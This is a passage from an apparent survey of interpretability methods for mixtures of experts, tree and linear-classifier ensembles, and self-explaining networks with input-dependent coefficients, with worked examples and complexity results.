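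Their alternative groups inputs by how much worse the prediction gets without each feature, then explains each group separately. If a group lies entirely within one expert's region, the other experts cannot affect its explanation. But the grouping can fail. They give the counterexample of x₂ multiplied by the sign of x₁, which is the x(2z − 1) model in another notation. The squared loss from leaving out a feature is the same for both features and in both regions, so the method can't separate the regions unless it also uses the sign of the change.

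Averaging over hidden features can also create records that don't occur in the data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, warn that common versions of Shapley values then depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A mixture seems especially vulnerable, because the gate may send such a record to an expert that wasn't trained to handle similar ones.

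### Credit for features acting together

In the x(2z − 1) model, ½ and ½ is a fair division, but it doesn't show that neither feature has any effect on average without the other. With the same data, x/2 + z − ½ has the same Shapley values at this input, although its features act separately. Interaction indices distinguish the two models by giving credit to sets of features. The Shapley-Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes in its classification of attribution methods, gives x(2z − 1) a score of 0 for x, 0 for z and 1 for the pair. For x/2 + z − ½, the scores are ½, ½ and 0.

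*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the original 1999 interaction index dropped the requirement that scores add up to the total. For x(2z − 1), that index gives ½ to each feature and 1 to the pair, so the scores add up to 2. Later versions restored the requirement. Researchers are also working on computing interactions for larger models, as in *SPEX* (2025), for language models, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026).

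Adding up the experts' scores also fails for interactions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that one interaction measure is linear, so the scores of a fixed-weight ensemble are weighted sums of its members' scores. But neither x nor −x contains an interaction, so adding up the experts' scores gives the pair of inputs a score of 0, while the mixture's score is 1. One has to compute the interaction on the mixture itself.

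### How wide a neighbourhood to fit

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one, usually linear. It generates a set S of nearby inputs a, runs the model on them, and chooses the function g that minimizes

(1/|S|) Σ π(x, a)[F(a) − g(a)]² + Ω(g).

Here π gives more weight to inputs close to x, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

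For the two-line model, leave out the penalty and fit a straight line by least squares to evenly spaced inputs centred on x = 5, all with equal weight:

| Range of inputs | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 4.99 to 5.01 | −1.50 |
| 4 to 6 | −1.38 |
| 3 to 7 | −1.11 |
| 0 to 10 | −0.31 |
| −2 to 12 | 0.00 |
| −5 to 15 | 0.27 |
| −45 to 55 | 0.85 |
| −995 to 1,005 | 0.99 |

Depending on the range they choose, someone fitting a line to this model could report that x lowers the output, has no effect on it, or raises it by about one unit for each unit increase in x. Each of these lines is the best fit over its range.

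Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved a result that explains the pattern in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. When the nearby inputs follow a bell curve around x, the fitted slope approaches the covariance of the input and output divided by the variance of the input as the number of samples grows. This equals the average gradient over the neighbourhood. Evenly spaced inputs also give an average gradient, but with more weight on the middle of the range. In the two-line model, the gate causes a total drop of 10, nearly all of it between 0 and 10. A narrow range contains only the steepest part of the drop. Widening the range adds long stretches where the slope is +1, while the drop stays the same size, so the drop has less effect on the average.

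Agarwal and colleagues also showed that their version of LIME is linear in the model, so its fits add up under fixed weights. Each expert has a fitted slope of +1 at every width, so combining their slopes with fixed weights also gives +1. This is close to the mixture's fitted slope only when the range is very wide.

The width is hard to choose. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a model of wine data and found that changing the width could alter the explanation drastically. At a setting of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies, and recommends large widths, partly to avoid settings where coefficients vanish. For a mixture, however, a wide neighbourhood can hide a reversal like the one at x = 5. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024),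 there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width when the true structure is unknown.

### When holding the gate still is right

The frozen-gate answer is wrong as an account of the mixture's slope, but it exactly describes how the output changes while the gate stays fixed. Suppose z in the x(2z − 1) model records which of two countries an applicant lives in, and the applicant isn't going to move. With z = 1, the model is x for this person, and the selected expert's explanation, 1 for x and 0 for z, is complete. Similarly, behind a hard gate, an expert's slopes are exact for any change that keeps the input inside the expert's region. In this sense, *CoCoAFusE* can reasonably credit mixtures with local explainability.

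One can get the same answer from a method applied to the whole mixture by choosing what to compare the input with. Integrated gradients, a technique from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Suppose z can take any value between 0 and 1, as in a soft gate, and we explain the input x = 1, z = 1 again. A baseline of x = 0, z = 1 gives 1 for x and 0 for z, which is the frozen-gate answer. A baseline of x = 0, z = ½ gives ½ for each, and a baseline of x = 0, z = 0 gives 0 for x and 1 for z. The baseline output is 0 in all three cases, so the attributions always sum to 1, but they are divided differently because the gate moves a different distance from each baseline to the input.

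Explaining the gate separately can reveal effects on routing that a frozen-gate attribution misses. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports an experiment on Qwen, a language model with routed experts. Suppressing one attention head, a component that passes information between words, cut the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and lowered a score for ranking the right answer by 29%. In a companion experiment, forcing one expert to be active whatever the router's output recovered 85% of the original score. But knowing what changes the gate is not enough to predict how the output will change, because the effect of shifting weight between experts depends on the difference between their outputs. In the x(2z − 1) model that difference is 2x, so raising z raises the output when x = 1 and lowers it when x = −1.

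### Matching the number to the question

The full gradient shows how very small changes to the input affect the output, and running the model on the altered input shows the effect of larger ones. Shapley values are a poor substitute. In the two-line model, with x spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average output is 10. Since x is the only feature, its Shapley value is F(x) − 10. At x = 4 that is +1.31, even though raising x lowers the output there, and at x = 5, where the output is falling fastest, it is zero. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring whether raising a feature raises the output. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly.

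Shapley values and integrated gradients are better suited to explaining what produced an output, provided that one states the comparison being made. The lender's auditor could reasonably compare an applicant with the average applicant or with other applicants whom the gate treats the same way, but only the first comparison lets the gate vary and can therefore reveal that age matters.

A mixture's general behavior is harder to work out from any of these numbers. Over all four inputs of the x(2z − 1) model, the average Shapley value of each feature is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The average size, ignoring signs, is ½ for each, which correctly shows that both features matter, but not how. A single line fitted over the whole range of the two-line model misses the drop. A plot of the mixture's output shows everything when there are one or two features, but with more, one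 has to find the regions where the gate behaves differently and describe the model in each.

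## Votes among decision trees and linear classifiers

A model can become hard to interpret even if its mixing weights are the same for every input. This can happen when every component outputs yes or no and the ensemble goes with the majority. Some questions that a computer can answer quickly about each component become intractable for the ensemble, sometimes with only two components.

Votes like this are common in healthcare, law, finance and security, where many organisations use random forests. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data, and it outputs the class that most trees choose. Boosted trees, which the XGBoost software produces, are trained one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier trees, and their outputs count with fixed but unequal weights. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*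 (2026) describes the usual view that the path through a single tree explains that tree's output, but the ensemble becomes less interpretable as the number of trees grows.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) gave proofs to support the impression that an ensemble of interpretable models can be hard to interpret. They also asked whether the difficulty comes from the number of components, their size or their type.

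### A measure based on computing time

They use a measure that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. It compares classes of models, such as decision trees, on a chosen query, meaning a question about a model's predictions. One class of models is more interpretable than another for that query if the query belongs to a strictly lower complexity class for the first than for the second. Roughly, this means that the time a computer needs to answer it grows much more slowly as the models get bigger. This is called computational interpretability, as opposed to interpretability for people.

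Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, and an author who wants to know why. The editor might reply that the software would reject any paper with that length and font size. A set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if no change to the other features can alter that output while the features in the set keep their current values. One query checks whether a given set is a sufficient reason, and another finds the smallest sufficient reason.

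The editor could instead name the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or report that the software accepts only one in twenty papers that cite nothing from the journal. The second answer requires counting completions, which means fixing some features, letting the rest take every combination of values, and counting how often the software accepts. Bassan and colleagues add a fifth query, computing a feature's Shapley value when the features are independent.

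A query is polynomial if the time to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and computer scientists usually count such queries as easy. The harder classes in the results are:

- NP, where a yes is quick to verify given the right evidence. If someone claims that changing three features would get the paper accepted, anyone can make the change and run the model.
- coNP, where a no is quick to verify. A single counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason.
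- Σ₂ᴾ, which has two layers, as in "is there a small set of features such that every completion gives the same output?" Even verifying a proposed set means ruling out every counterexample.
- #P, which contains counting problems.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no problem that is hard for any of these four classes is polynomial. The table gives the results of Bassan and colleagues, together with earlier ones:

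| Query | One tree | Vote among trees | One linear classifier | Vote among linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
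| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

For a single decision tree, one can find the smallest change that flips the output by counting, for each leaf with the opposite output, the tests on its path that the input fails. The lowest count is the size of that change. A single linear classifier outputs yes if a weighted total of its features reaches a threshold, so one can rank the features by how far flipping each would push the total toward the other side, then flip them in that order until the output changes. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. It doesn't help count completions, because the number of combinations that reach the threshold depends on how all the weights add up.

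These shortcuts fail when models vote. Suppose tree A votes yes if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, tree B votes yes if x₁ is 0, and tree C votes yes if x₂ is 0. Add two trees that always vote yes. A yes from A, B or C then gives a majority of the five, and at least one of them votes yes on every input. The forest therefore always outputs yes, so even the empty set of features is a sufficient reason.

Now let tree C also require x₃ to be 1. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 gets only two votes, so the output is no. This exception is a gap between the conditions the trees check, and one can find it only by considering the trees together. Deciding whether a list of such conditions covers every case is a classic coNP-complete problem. Bassan and colleagues turn any list of n conditions into an ensemble by adding n − 1 components that always vote yes. Linear classifiers can check the same conditions, so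 the construction works for them too.

### Two linear classifiers and an exact total

Two linear classifiers are enough to make a combined model hard to interpret. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any subset of a given set of positive whole numbers adds up to exactly a target T, and which is NP-complete.

The subset-sum problem is to choose numbers from a list of positive numbers so that they add up to a target T. Suppose each feature of an input determines whether one of the numbers is included in the total. One linear classifier can then test whether the total is at least T, and another whether it is at most T. It is easy to find out whether any input passes either test alone, because the largest total comes from including every number and the smallest from including none. But an input that passes both tests has a total of exactly T, so finding one solves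 the subset-sum problem.

Bassan and colleagues use the opposite tests because of how they break ties. In their definition, an ensemble of k classifiers outputs yes if at least k/2 of them, rounded up, vote yes. With two classifiers, a single yes is enough. Their pair therefore tests for "below T" and "above T", and the ensemble outputs no only when the total is exactly T. Here is what happens with the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a target of 17:

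| Numbers switched on | Total | Below 17? | Above 17? | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 5, 9 | 14 | yes | no | yes |
| 3, 14 | 17 | no | no | no |
| 3, 5, 9 | 17 | no | no | no |
| 5, 14 | 19 | no | yes | yes |

The ensemble outputs yes when every feature is off, but other inputs can change the output because two subsets of the four numbers add up to T, which is 17. Raising T to 18 makes the ensemble output yes for every input, because none of the 16 subsets adds up to 18. This change moves both classifiers' thresholds by only one and leaves their weights the same. Four numbers take a minute to check by hand, but 40 numbers have more than a trillion subsets.

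The smallest change is hard to find for the same reason. When T is 17 and every number is off, the smallest change that produces a no is to switch on the numbers 3 and 14. Finding it requires finding the smallest subset that adds up to T.

The hardness doesn't depend on this tie rule. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) instead requires more than half of the components to vote yes. Under that rule, the "below" and "above" pair would always output no, because the two can't both vote yes, and the question would be trivial. But the pair "at least T" and "at most T" would output yes only at exactly T, which is just as hard to analyse. One can also remove ties from the original pair by adding a third classifier that always votes yes.

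The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. When they are small, a program can list the totals it can reach instead of going through the subsets. Sixty whole numbers from 1 to 100 have more than 10¹⁸ subsets but no more than 6,001 different totals. The problem for two classifiers is therefore hard only if the weights are very large or very precise, and rounding them may make it manageable. But rounding doesn't make large ensembles manageable. Bassan and colleagues show that with small whole-number weights, counting completions and computing Shapley values become easy for one linear classifier but stay #P-hard for ensembles of them.

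The proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five classifiers. The first two are the "below T" and "above T" pair, and the third always votes yes. The fourth votes yes if at least k of certain features are on, and the fifth votes yes only for the original input, in which every feature is on.

If k of those features are fixed to on, two yes votes are certain. The pair provides the third, which makes a majority, unless the remaining features bring the total to exactly T. Finding a sufficient reason of size k therefore means choosing k features so that the rest cannot bring the total to exactly T. This two-layered problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. But the query is already intractable with two classifiers, because it includes checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason.

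### Smaller trees or fewer trees

In the worst case, making each tree smaller doesn't make a forest easier to explain. Checking whether a set of conditions covers every case remains coNP-complete even when each condition involves only three features, and a tree that checks such a condition needs only four leaves. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five queries remain intractable for components of constant size, whether they are trees, linear classifiers or neural networks.

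Trees with a single test are an exception. If the features are yes-or-no, each such tree's output is a linear function of the one feature it tests, so a vote among any number of these trees is a single linear classifier. The vote becomes harder to interpret when individual trees combine features.

Using fewer trees helps. For any combination of one leaf from each tree, if the tests on the paths to those leaves don't contradict one another, they describe a block of inputs on which each tree's vote is constant. Together, these blocks cover every possible input. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 combinations, and k trees with m leaves each have mᵏ, which is polynomial in m when k is fixed.

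With a fixed number of trees, one can check a sufficient reason, find the smallest change, count completions and compute Shapley values in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for one tree. But one can find a sufficient reason from which no single feature can be dropped in polynomial time, and this may be good enough in practice.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Five trees with 1,000 leaves each have 10¹⁵ combinations of leaves, and a hundred trees with 20 leaves each have about 10¹³⁰. Faster algorithms may exist, but the hardness results imply, on standard assumptions, that the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of trees.

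Ordyniak and colleagues found that the total number of leaves matters less than the number with the rarer output. A few trees can be manageable even if each has thousands of leaves, as long as only a handful of each tree's leaves output yes. Making every tree test the features in the same order gives no such advantage.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones when interpretability is a priority. This is sensible advice about computing time, except for trees with a single test, but it isn't obviously good for someone who has to read the trees because, as Lipton noted, deep trees aren't always transparent.

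### Rule sets and additive models

Rule sets show an even sharper contrast between readability and computing time. A rule set is a collection of statements such as "if the applicant has no income and has missed a payment, reject", with a default output when no rule applies. Rule sets are among the easiest models to read, but Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is coNP-hard even for a single rule set with short rules. A rule set has the same kind of gaps as the forest of trees A, B and C, because its output also depends on whether at least one of several conditions holds.

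Additive models give each feature its own component and sum the outputs. The components can be smooth curves, small neural networks or groups of boosted trees, and models of the last type are called explainable boosting machines. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that if every feature takes one of a few values, the kind of component doesn't matter for finding sufficient reasons and smallest changes. In that case, a program can tabulate each component's outputs and then rank the features as it would for a linear classifier.

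With continuous features and neural components, these queries become intractable, because even finding the highest and lowest output of one component is hard. In a vote among linear classifiers, the components are simple, and the difficulty comes from combining them.

Turning an additive model's numerical score into a yes-or-no decision can make its Shapley values much harder to compute. When each feature has only a few possible values, computing Shapley values for the score takes polynomial time, but computing them is #P-hard once a threshold turns the score into a class. The linearity property of Shapley values applies to the sum that produces the score, but not to the result of thresholding it.

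Shapley values with independent features also take polynomial time to compute for a forest that outputs the average of its trees' scores, because of the same property. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz list this query as hard for tree ensembles, which they group with neural networks, but that can't be right for a plain sum of trees. For intractable cases, they suggest sorting continuous features into a few bins and rounding the model's coefficients.

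### When an ensemble merges into one model

Bassan and colleagues found no gap in difficulty between one neural network and a vote among several. Placing the networks side by side and adding a layer that combines their outputs produces a single network of about the same total size as the ensemble, so any query is roughly as hard for the ensemble as for a single network. Averaging linear regressions creates no gap either, because the average is itself a linear regression.

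That doesn't make an ensemble of networks easy to interpret, because the queries are already intractable for one network. These complexity classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, but by using a finer scale and restricting the weights, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

Some mixtures with input-dependent weights can also be merged into a single model. If the gate is a decision tree that sends each input to one of several other decision trees, each of those trees can be attached to the gate's leaves that lead to it. The result is one larger decision tree, for which four of the five queries can be answered in polynomial time. By this measure, the mixture is easier to interpret than a vote among the same trees with fixed weights. Here, whether the combined model can be written compactly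 in a tractable form matters more than whether its weights are fixed.

### Hard to answer or hard to understand?

The vote between two linear classifiers in the subset-sum example is interpretable in some ways. One sentence describes the ensemble completely: it outputs yes unless the chosen numbers add up to exactly 17. It is simulatable, because a person can run it on any input in a few seconds, and decomposable, because every weight has an obvious meaning. But a person can't easily establish facts about all its inputs at once, and even a sufficient reason for one prediction is a fact about many other inputs.

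Counting completions is #P-complete even for a single linear classifier, so if one hard query were enough to make a model uninterpretable, a linear classifier would be uninterpretable too. No person could take in a tree with a million leaves, yet such a tree does well on most queries because the measure allows computing time to grow with the size of the model.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of query and apply only to the worst case. They present the measure as a way to test whether common beliefs about interpretable models have a counterpart in complexity theory, not as the definitive notion of interpretability. None of these studies had human participants.

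The worst case may also be rare in practice, since a forest trained on loan records need not resemble one that a theorist built to encode a difficult problem. Researchers have translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and used general-purpose solvers to find explanations with guarantees, though the solvers can still take exponential time on some forests.

Approximate answers often take much less computation. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can estimate the number of a linear classifier's completions to within any chosen percentage of the true number, which is impossible for neural networks under standard assumptions. If an error of one percentage point in the share of completions is acceptable, random sampling works for any model that runs quickly. About 9,600 random completions are enough to get that close 95% of the time.

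Sampling can't establish a sufficient reason, however. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that, given their income and existing debts, nothing else in the application could have changed the rejection. If the lender's forest uses 40 other yes-or-no features, those features have more than a trillion possible combinations. Only one combination might change the decision, and 9,600 samples would almost certainly miss it. To justify the claim, the lender needs a proof that covers every combination, and for a large forest there may be no quick way to get one.

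## Linear models whose coefficients depend on the input

A lender that can't get guarantees from a large forest might prefer a model that produces a short linear formula for each applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed such a model. In its simplest form, a self-explaining neural network computes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ,

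where a neural network works out the coefficients θ(x) afresh for each input. One applicant's score might be 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt, and another's 0.1 × income − 1.2 × debt.

A linear model whose coefficients depend on the input is an extreme mixture of experts. Every possible list of coefficients is a linear expert, and the network acts as a hard gate that picks one from this continuum. Unlike with an ordinary hard gate, any small change in x can change the expert, so the coefficients θ(x) may differ from the model's slopes even at x.

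### The linear form guarantees nothing

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that, without further constraints, their model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. The proof takes one line. For any function f, let θ(x) = f(x)x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Then for every nonzero x,

θ(x)ᵀx = f(x)(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = f(x).

So any function can be written as a linear formula with input-dependent coefficients, plus an offset if its output at x = 0 isn't zero. The coefficients can be badly misleading. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the construction gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 at the input (3, 1), as if raising x₂ would raise the output, when it would actually lower it.

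Many other choices of θ work too, because the coefficients have to satisfy only one equation at each input. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4) its output is 14, and all of these coefficients reproduce it:

| Coefficients | Output | Total size of coefficients | Distance from the true slopes |
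|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (the true slopes) | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.4 and 2.8 (the one-line construction) | 14 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| 7 and 0 | 14 | 7 | 6.71 |
| 0 and 3.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.12 |

Hammer and colleagues study networks with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, meant to keep formulas short. They argue that the penalty encourages false explanations. It wouldn't favour their own example, coefficients of 7 and 0, which has the largest total in the table, but it would favour 0 and 3.5, which leaves out a feature that matters.

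Trained networks do learn coefficients like these. In a synthetic experiment, the true slopes at one input were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009. A reader would have concluded that neither feature had any effect. Yet the network's predictions were almost as accurate as those of the function that generated the data, with a mean squared error of 0.0115 compared with 0.0100.

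Language models can also take this form. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes the nonlinear parts of several models, including their attention weights, at the values they take for a given text. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output for that text to about one part in a million. Each text has a different map, and a map made for one text fails even on very similar inputs.

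### Making the coefficients match the slopes

By the product rule, the slope of θ(x)ᵀx in feature i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = θᵢ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂θⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The sum is the gate's contribution to the slope, as in the two-line mixture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola address the problem by making this sum small during training.

These models replace the raw features with a short list of concepts h(x), so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x), where θ(x) gives the coefficients. For a table of data, h(x) can be x itself. For images, where single pixels mean little, a second network learns the concepts. It must reconstruct the image from them, which helps preserve relevant information, and a sparsity penalty discourages overlap between concepts. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most.

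If θ were constant, the slope of f with respect to the concepts would be θ. The chain rule would then give ∇f(x) = θᵀJ(x), where ∇f is the gradient and J(x) lists how fast each concept changes with each raw input. The training objective therefore includes the penalty

λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

and a larger λ puts more emphasis on it relative to accuracy. When h(x) = x, the norm is the distance in the last column of the table.

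How much the penalty restricts the model depends on the offset. Without an offset, a function that is smooth everywhere, including at zero, has zero penalty at every input only if it is linear. *CoxSE* (2024), which adapts the design to predicting survival times, likewise reports that the network becomes a linear model when the penalty is very strong. But if the offset can also depend on the input, any smooth function f can have zero penalty, with θ(x) = ∇f(x) and the offset making up the difference. The coefficients then accurately describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, but they are just the gradient, which standard software can compute for any network.

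Hammer and colleagues object to using the exact gradient because it can pick up tiny fluctuations in the network's output, and because penalizing it requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute and use a lot of memory. They instead create artificial inputs between a training record and its neighbours, and penalize the squared difference between the network's output at those inputs and the prediction from the original record's formula. This applies LIME's fitting criterion during training. In the synthetic experiment, this penalty changed the coefficients to 0.66 and 0.91, very close to the true slopes, while the error rose only to 0.0118.

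### What the original tests measured

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), several standard tables from the UCI repository, and the COMPAS data, which contain criminal defendants' records labelled with a company's reoffending risk scores. They also showed examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. To measure stability at an input x, they searched its neighbourhood for the x′ that maximizes

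‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

the change in the coefficients relative to the change in the concepts. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

Self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods tested. The search for worst-case instability was much less thorough for LIME and SHAP because they are slow to run, which should have made them look more stable than they are. But each LIME and SHAP explanation used only 100 samples, so some of their instability may have been sampling noise.

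Even at its strongest setting, the penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST only from 99.11% to 98.7%. A moderate penalty often improved accuracy. On COMPAS, the network scored 82.02% and logistic regression scored 78.54%, so the varying coefficients added about 3.5 points.

Another test checked whether the coefficients were faithful by removing concepts, which meant setting their coefficients to zero, and measuring how far the prediction fell. Setting a coefficient to zero lowers the total by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), whatever the coefficient means, so the test could not reveal a problem with coefficients like 7 and 0.

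### How far one formula reaches

If the coefficients are the true slopes and change by at most L per unit of distance, the formula's error at a distance r from the original input is at most Lr²/2. For the two-line mixture, F(x) = x + 10σ(5 − x), the formula with the true slope at x = 5 is 17.5 − 1.5x. This formula is close at x = 5.5, where it predicts 9.25 and the mixture outputs 9.28, but far off at x = 8, where it predicts 5.5 and the mixture outputs 8.47.

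Stability therefore makes the formula useful for small changes. This matters because people often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar ones (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*). An applicant who reads that debt has a coefficient of −0.7 will expect the coefficient to stay roughly the same after paying off some of the debt.

The formula for one input doesn't explain the whole model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want a model that is simple locally but not globally, because global simplicity would sacrifice capacity. A regulator could collect the formulas for a thousand applicants and still not know the next applicant's formula, which depends on the network that computes the coefficients θ. More stability isn't always better, either. In the *CoxSE* experiments, the most stable model was the ordinary linear one, which uses the same coefficients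 for everybody.

### Stable coefficients, unreliable concepts

The penalty constrains the coefficients, but an explanation also includes the concepts. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and looked for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not the predicted digit. They could give a 9 the concepts of a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. The coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concepts to an image of another digit than unaltered images were to other images of their own digit.

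The stability measure can't detect this problem because it divides by the change in the concepts. If the concepts change a lot while the coefficients stay steady, the score is excellent. A similar attack by Zheng and colleagues also succeeded against a network whose coefficients are the same for every input, which gives it a perfect score of zero.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that self-explaining networks with learned concepts multiply the outputs of two black boxes. Their design, PiNets, keeps the network that computes the coefficients but applies them to features the user chooses, such as pixels. They tested it on detecting whether artificial images contained a triangle. One version, with a simple final stage that ignored the layout of the image, classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles' pixels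 only about as well as chance.

A final stage that preserves the layout did much better, and showing the network where the triangles were in just 25 training images improved it substantially. These scores measure whether the coefficients fall where a person would look, not whether they match the network's slopes. Lobet and Chiaromonte also show that the average of several PiNets is a PiNet with averaged coefficients, so fixed weights are harmless for these models too.

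### Keeping the context separate from the features

Statisticians have used input-dependent coefficients since 1993, when Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, write the predictor as

β₀ + x₁β₁(r₁) + … + xₚβₚ(rₚ),

where each coefficient βⱼ is a smooth function of another variable rⱼ, called an effect modifier. The modifier might be time or, in an example from *Adding structure to generalized additive models, with applications in ecology* (2025), geographic location. If the modifiers are not among the x's, the slope in xⱼ is exactly βⱼ(rⱼ), without any penalty, as with a feature kept out of a gate. Self-explaining networks lose this advantage by letting every feature modify every coefficient.

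Marcinkevičs and Vogt consider varying-coefficient models only locally interpretable because the coefficients differ between data points. That seems too strict when each coefficient has a single modifier, since a reader can then plot β₁ against r₁ and see every slope the model can use for x₁. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) are more permissive in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, where they say that a model built from simple context-specific parts can stay interpretable if the map from context to parts is smooth or sparse.

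In some recent versions, the map from inputs to coefficients is easy to read. *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom* (2026) examines models in which a small tree sets each coefficient, so income might have one slope for applicants up to age 40 and another for older ones. *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (2026) builds a network that can represent a separate linear model for each interval of one context variable.

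Contextual explanation networks keep the context separate from the linear model's inputs, but allow a complicated context, such as an image or a text. In *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017), a neural network reads the context c and blends coefficients from a fixed dictionary of sparse linear models: θ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + … + α_K(c)θ_K. The blended model then takes the inputs x. Blending the coefficients gives the same score as blending the models' outputs, so this is a mixture of linear experts whose gate uses only the context.

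They used the design to classify groups of households in Uganda as poor or not poor, with satellite images as the context and 65 survey variables as x. Although the dictionary had 16 formulas, the network mostly used two, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. A reader can therefore get a fair picture of the whole model from two formulas and a rough rule for choosing between them. Accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 75.7% for a single logistic regression on the survey variables and 77.9% for an ordinary mixture of experts. The lead over the mixture of experts is about five of the 142 test cases.

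If the context alone predicts the answer, however, the network can pick one formula for every poor household and another for the rest. The predictions would be accurate but wouldn't really depend on the survey variables. Al-Shedivat and colleagues discourage this by rewarding the network when the choice of formula leaves the answer uncertain. In Uganda, the remaining uncertainty was about 77% for one formula and 72% for the other, where 0% would mean that the choice of formula determined the answer.

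The separation also requires that x can change while c stays fixed. For example, a survey answer can change while the satellite image stays the same. But if x consists of features extracted from the same image as c, changing x without changing c describes an input that can't exist, so the coefficients can't be interpreted as effects.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) give up the separation but fit each formula to many records at once. They start from a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts new rows of a table from labelled examples, and fit one linear model to its predictions over the whole dataset. For each new input, they then find the training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the input's, fit a second linear model to the first one's errors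 on those rows, and add the two sets of coefficients. Arbitrary coefficients such as 7 and 0 are less likely here, because they would have to work for all the neighbouring rows.

Over 386 evaluations, average accuracy was 1.1 percentage points below the foundation model's. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a formula's coefficients don't show how the features affected the choice of rows or the fitting of the coefficients.

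## Sales forecasting with twenty interpretable experts, and what people could predict

The model in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (IME) has a fixed set of formulas, called experts, and a gate that picks one for each input, rather than a new formula for every input. The paper compares a readable gate with a neural one, using the same kinds of experts, which shows how much accuracy depends on the gate. It also tests whether people could predict how the model would respond to a change.

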